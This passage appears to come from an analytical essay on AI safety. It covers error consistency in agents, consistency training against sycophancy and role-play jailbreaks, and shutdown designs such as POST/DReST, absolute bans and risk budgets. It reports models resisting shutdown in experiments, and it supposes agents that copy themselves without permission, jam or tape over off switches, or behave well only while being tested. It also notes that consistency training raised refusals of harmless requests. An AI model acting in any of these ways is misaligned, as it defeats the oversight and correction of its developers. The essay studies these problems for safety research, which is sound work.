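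Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence, because averaging *E* independent attempts cuts variance to 1/*E* of its original value and leaves bias unchanged. For the model in the third row of the multiple-choice table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. The researchers confirmed the pattern by combining up to 32 answers from o4-mini on the science questions.

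An agent often can't reduce variation by repeating an action 32 times and averaging the results, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. It can still compare several plans before acting, or check its work between steps. Whether variation builds up over a long task therefore depends partly on how many of its actions the agent can undo.

### Whether inconsistent errors mean inconsistent goals

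Critics of the paper object that variation in errors is not the same as incoherence of goals. A burglar who tries a different window every night fails in a different way each time, but has the same goal throughout. A poker player may bluff at random because a predictable player would lose. And a broken program that always prints "B" has an error-incoherence of zero on any question where B is wrong, although it has no goals.

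The measure also differs from coherence in decision theory. An agent with cyclic preferences could pay to go through the same cycle of trades on every attempt and so have no variance, while an agent that satisfies all four axioms could have high variance because its arithmetic is unreliable.

Another objection is that bias can come from mistaken knowledge rather than from a goal. When a model always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it's probably because the model has learned something false, not because it has a goal of making people believe that answer. A fall in bias on such questions shows that the model knows more chemistry, but it's little evidence about whether a capable model would consistently pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend.

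Critics also thought the paper overstated the effect of size, since in most of its experiments larger models were at least as consistent in their errors as smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues replied that the experiments were hard to combine, and that their most reliable result was that errors became less consistent as attempts got longer. In their revised blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

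They accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and explained that they had measured only whether a model's errors agree across attempts. But they maintained that the measure is relevant to goals, because a model that reliably pursued the wrong goal would produce the same bad result repeatedly, which would appear as bias. They also trust measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to future systems.

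The reply is right about an agent that skilfully pursues a wrong goal on a task where the goal affects the outcome. But we can't infer from high variance that a model has no stable goal. We would also see high variance if the model had a stable goal but often failed to achieve it, or if its goal made no difference to the test questions. The paper is good evidence that models from 2025 failed less predictably as tasks got longer, but much weaker evidence that they had no stable goals.

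### Separating unstable goals from unreliable execution

To find out why a model's results vary, researchers need to observe its goal separately from its success. They could have a model plan the same full day of deliveries in a simulated city hundreds of times. The model would have to balance time against energy without being told how much each is worth.

At several points in each attempt, the model would also choose between two routes, with the minutes and watt-hours listed for each. These choices need no planning, so they would show how the model is trading time against energy at that moment. The researchers would have to make each choice part of the simulated work, since questionnaire answers might not predict what the model does. They should also vary the order of the routes to rule out position bias. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*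 (2026) similarly compares models' predicted and actual results only in the last round of a game, when there are no later moves to plan for.

The quick choices would distinguish three cases that look alike in the final results:

- If they imply the same exchange rate in every attempt but the day's results vary, the model has a stable goal and carries it out unreliably.
- If they fit one rate within each attempt but different rates in different attempts, the model adopts a new goal each time.
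- If the rate changes during a single attempt, the goal drifts as the model works.

Researchers could then calculate how much of the variation in energy use comes from unstable goals and how much from unreliable execution. Suppose the model favours speed in half its attempts, using 1,060 watt-hours on average, and favours saving energy in the other half, using 1,000. Within each half, the standard deviation is 40 watt-hours. Each average is 30 watt-hours from the overall mean, so unstable goals contribute a variance of 30² = 900. Unreliable execution contributes 40² = 1,600, so unstable goals account for 36% of the total variance.

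Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment and telling the model exactly how many watt-hours a minute is worth. If the model adopts this exchange rate, the variation caused by unstable goals should disappear and the rest should remain. With open models, they could also examine the network's internal activity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a pattern of activity in two such models that tracks their preferences as they shift between prompts. If that pattern differed between attempts in the same way as the quick choices, it would be further evidence that the goal itself had changed.

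Finally, the researchers should lengthen the day from ten deliveries to a hundred and then a thousand. If the hot mess view is right about goals, the exchange rates should vary more as the work gets longer. If the rates stay fixed and only the results vary more, longer tasks make the model less reliable without making its goals less stable.

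## Would more consistent AI agents be safer?

Greater consistency would prevent many of the accidents that agents cause when they pursue harmless goals erratically, but it would also make an agent with a harmful goal more effective. An agent that steadily pursues a goal nobody intended can do much more damage than those accidents, because its actions add up.

### Accidents and steady pursuit

A delivery robot that fails at random on one road crossing in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 test crossings without a mistake. A robot that fails at every crossing with a raised kerb will fail the first test that includes one, and its engineers can then fix the fault. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar case for language models. They expect a model to be easier to oversee if it behaves more consistently and can reliably describe its own behaviour.

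But harmful plans need consistency too. An agent might need 20 steps to copy itself to another computer without permission. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the plan about 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the plan about 98% of the time. On the hot mess view, erratic accidents are the more likely danger from very capable systems, but the experiments behind that view measured errors rather than goals.

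Pres and colleagues also warn that a model under strong pressure to be consistent everywhere may form a stable picture of itself, because one account of its tendencies is more compact than a long list of separate habits. The model could use that picture to recognise when developers are testing it, and if it had a harmful goal, it could behave well until the test was over. They don't think this settles the matter, since training a model to explain its actions accurately should also make deception harder to keep up.

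Such a model would have a consistent goal but inconsistent behaviour. Developers want a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in use, whatever its goals are. They should want its goals to be stable only if the goals are acceptable or people can still correct them. So it matters which parts of an agent developers make consistent, and they may have good reasons to leave some of its preferences incomplete or to rule out some actions.

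### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Language models often agree with a user's mistaken opinion, which researchers call *sycophancy*. They are also vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as role-play. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures of consistency, because a cue that should make no difference changes the answer. The paper's more effective method against jailbreaks has three steps.

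1. Record the model's own answer to a clean request, one without the cue.
2. Add the cue, such as a role-play scenario or the user's wrong opinion.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered request.

A second method trains the model to have similar internal activity, rather than similar answers, with and without the cue. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, but they gave different results on jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

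| What the training matched | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

These figures are averages over two sets of tests. On one of the jailbreak sets, matching answers cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also refused substantially more harmless requests. The researchers had picked harmless requests that look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than in this test. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would help.

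The method copies whatever the model already does. For the jailbreak training, the researchers kept only requests that the model had refused in their clean form, and they warn that without this filter the training could make a model consistently unsafe. According to Pres and colleagues, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models set up to study the problem. The early experiments covered only two kinds of failure, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds four more.

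Pres and colleagues propose a general version. Developers would score each group of related answers 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not, then add this score, with some weight, to the usual training objective. Developers would still need the usual objective because a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving only cautious, unhelpful answers. Pres and colleagues don't want perfect consistency, and they accept that too much could make a model rigid where context should change its answer.

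The training can make a model's answers agree across rewordings, an invariance that the four axioms presuppose, but the model's preferences could still be incoherent. It could choose Fast over Medium, Medium over Slow and Slow over Fast however the questions were phrased, and so pass every rewording test despite having a preference cycle. Developers could also use the general version to target cycles, by asking about all three pairs and giving −1 if the answers form a cycle. But a model that ranked routes alphabetically would get a perfect score, so developers would still need another way to teach it which routes are better.

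### Having no preference about shutdown

An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have a preference gap about when they are shut down. His condition is called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), where a *trajectory* is everything that happens until someone shuts the agent down. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

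A delivery robot with such preferences prefers 10 deliveries to 8 in a short shift, and 20 to 15 in a long one. But it has no preference between a short shift with 10 deliveries and a long shift with 20. Raising the 20 to 21 doesn't create a preference, so by the small-improvement test this is a gap rather than a tie.

In practice, the robot rarely knows how long its shift will be, so it has to choose between lotteries. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot should choose if it satisfies POST and some further conditions. The robot works out a plan's expected utility given each possible shift length, then adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. In this illustration, utility is the number of deliveries.

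| Plan | Short shift | Long shift | Chance of a long shift | Weighted average | Unweighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Jam the off switch, then work | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 | 28 |

An ordinary maximiser of expected deliveries jams the switch, because 18 is more than 15. The POST robot works normally, because jamming the switch would mean one fewer delivery in either kind of shift, and it places no value on making a long shift more likely. It behaves as if it couldn't affect when people shut it down. This protection depends on resistance reducing the number of deliveries. If jamming the switch took no time, both plans would have a sum of 30, and the rule wouldn't favour either.

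Developers can't train for POST simply by rewarding deliveries. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times but can't remember earlier attempts. On attempt *i*, it receives this reward for a coin of value *c*:

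reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *a* is the number of earlier attempts with the length the agent has now chosen, *k* is the number of available lengths, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1, such as 0.9. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of longer runs. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one on its first two attempts, another short run on the third attempt multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a long run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

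The researchers measure *usefulness* as the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose, and *neutrality* as the randomness of its choice between lengths. With two lengths, neutrality runs from 0 to 1, and an agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75. Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned to be useful and neutral with little extra training. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Agents trained with two different algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. These agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choice reduced overfitting. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

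These scores show that the agents learned to choose at random, but not that they would accept shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post about the same work, describes a more direct test, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. This is a large improvement, but an agent that fully met the condition would never pay, and a trained model that samples its answers at random would still pay fairly often.

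### What the gap costs and whether it would last

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST makes agents give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer run lets it collect more coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand times as many coins. The agent's usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because each run is compared only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised the total would always choose the longer run, the preference they want to avoid.

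The loss may be worth accepting if capable agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would is weak. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Both experiments used models from 2025 and a task in which shutdown prevented no harm, so they are weak evidence about what more capable agents would do with more at stake.

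Another objection is that capable agents will fill their preference gaps. The money pump argument doesn't force them to, since an agent that plans ahead can avoid the loss. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that an agent can gain by filling its gaps is harder to dismiss. Suppose the robot has an equal chance of facing two situations. In one, it can swap a long shift with 15 deliveries for a short shift with 10. In the other, it can swap a short shift with 10 deliveries for a long shift with 20. If it refuses both swaps, it has an even chance of a long shift with 15 deliveries or a short one with 10. If it accepts both, the odds of each length stay the same but the long shift has 20 deliveries. A POST robot should therefore plan to accept both, and its choices will look as if it ranked the long shift with 20 first, the short shift second and the long shift with 15 last.

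If the robot stored that ranking as a permanent preference, it would have a reason to resist shutdown whenever a long shift with 20 deliveries was at stake. But the robot in the example doesn't have to store it. It accepted the swaps because they brought more deliveries at the same odds of a long shift, and if it compares whole plans afresh next time, it will still refuse to give anything up for better odds of a long shift. The objection is therefore strongest against agents that turn past choices into fixed habits, which training might well encourage.

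Later training could also close the gap directly. DReST penalises an agent that always chooses the same length, but ordinary training on long tasks rewards an agent for finishing, which it can't do if someone has shut it down. Consistency training could have a similar effect, because rewarding a model for making the same choice on every attempt would train away the randomness that DReST rewards. Chang's proposal avoids this conflict because her system asks a person to settle a hard choice instead of settling it at random.

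### Forbidding some trade-offs outright

Developers could also forbid an agent to do certain things whatever the benefit. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that such a ban is a good safeguard when developers are unsure of an agent's goals. Perhaps there is a one-in-a-billion chance that we would want an AI system to kill millions of people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that its goals have gone wrong in a way that would lead it to do so. If the system decides to kill them, it is about a million times more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right.

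Developers can also give an agent a duty not to interfere with its off switch. Unlike a POST agent, such an agent may still want to keep running, which would give it a motive to look for loopholes. For example, a robot that must not touch the switch might ask a passer-by to tape over it. Barrington accepts that developers would have to specify the duty precisely and successfully train the agent to follow it.

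The strictest kind of ban forbids any chance of the forbidden result, and it breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose a delivery robot prefers a punctual parcel to a late one, and a late one to killing a pedestrian. Continuity requires some lottery between a punctual parcel and a death to be exactly as good as a late parcel. Under the strict ban, a lottery with even a tiny chance of a death is worse than a late parcel, while a punctual parcel for certain is better, so no lottery is exactly as good. The ban is also unworkable. Every trip carries some chance of killing someone, so the robot can never leave the depot. If staying there also carries some risk, the ban forbids everything.

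Barrington's solution is for the agent to estimate how seriously each act is expected to violate its duties, round the result, and use expected value to choose between acts that round to the same number. If it rounds to the nearest 0.1 expected deaths, a 1% chance of killing one person counts as zero, but a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people still counts because it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A rule that ignored one-in-a-million chances would ignore the second risk.

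Rounding breaks a different axiom, independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with exactly one chamber loaded. He has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

| | Loaded chamber (1%) | Empty chamber (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But while he is unsure, the 1% risk rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger for the chance to save many people.

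Barrington replies that money pumps show only that an agent ends up with a worse outcome, and an agent with absolute duties doesn't judge its acts by outcomes alone. That is a good answer when the agent accepts a worse outcome to keep its duty. But suppose a machine will pull a gun's trigger if it is set to "pull", and it starts on "don't pull". Ronnie pays a penny to change the setting to "pull". He then learns whether the chamber is loaded and, either way, pays another penny to change the setting back. He has lost two pennies, and spending them did not help him keep his duty. He can avoid this by planning ahead, as agents with preference gaps can.

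Barrington also doubts that training would teach an agent to abandon its bans. Developers could punish it for taking a forbidden risk, such as giving a patient a headache pill that has a 50% chance of killing them, even when the result is good. Or they could train one part of the system to propose actions and another to veto them. In either case, dropping the ban wouldn't increase the agent's reward. This reply is convincing for training, but less reassuring for an agent that can rewrite its own rules.

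### How small risks add up

An agent can keep every act below a risk threshold and still build up a large total risk. If each act has a 1% chance of killing someone and the risks are independent, 100 acts have a 63% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests making the rounding stricter as an agent takes more risks, so that it can't split a forbidden act into permitted pieces.

One way to do this is to give the agent a fixed budget of risk. Suppose each delivery has a one-in-2-million chance of killing a pedestrian, and the robot must stop before its total reaches 0.05 expected deaths. It can make about 100,000 deliveries, which would take nearly 14 years at 20 a day. But a company with 1,000 such robots could cause about 50 deaths without any robot exceeding its budget. If the robots shared one budget, they would all have to stop after five days.

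A risk budget also makes the order of tasks important, because the robots might use it up on takeaway meals and have none left for urgent medicine. The designer could reserve part of it for important deliveries, or allow more risk when a delivery does more good. But that means deciding how many deliveries justify a given risk of death, which is the kind of trade-off the ban was supposed to prevent. Absolute bans are therefore easier to apply to acts that ordinary work almost never requires, such as disabling an off switch, than to harms that every useful activity makes slightly more likely.

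### Evidence that would favour one design

Researchers could compare the three designs by training a copy of the same model for each one and giving all the copies the same tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work, and the agent being tested can check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. This method would suit the comparison because the same tests can be used on different models and training methods.

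The tests should target each design's characteristic weakness. For consistency training, researchers could phrase the request in styles absent from the model's training. For preference gaps, they could let the agent give something up to delay shutdown, and steadily increase how much it would gain by running longer. If the gap is real, the agent should refuse however large the gain becomes. For bans, they could offer indirect ways to avoid shutdown that the ban doesn't mention, and add up the risks an agent takes over thousands of tasks. They should then train every copy further on ordinary long tasks and repeat the tests to check that the safeguards survive later training.

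Some copies should also start with a harmful goal that researchers have deliberately trained in. If consistency training makes that goal appear in more situations, developers should use the training only on behaviour they have already checked. Preference gaps would be better protection than a ban if these copies still accepted shutdown without losing much useful work. The ban would be better if the copies closed their gaps but continued to obey it, even when they had an easy loophole. Researchers would need to check whether the models could tell they were being tested, because a model with a harmful goal has a reason to accept shutdown when it expects the researchers to switch it back on.
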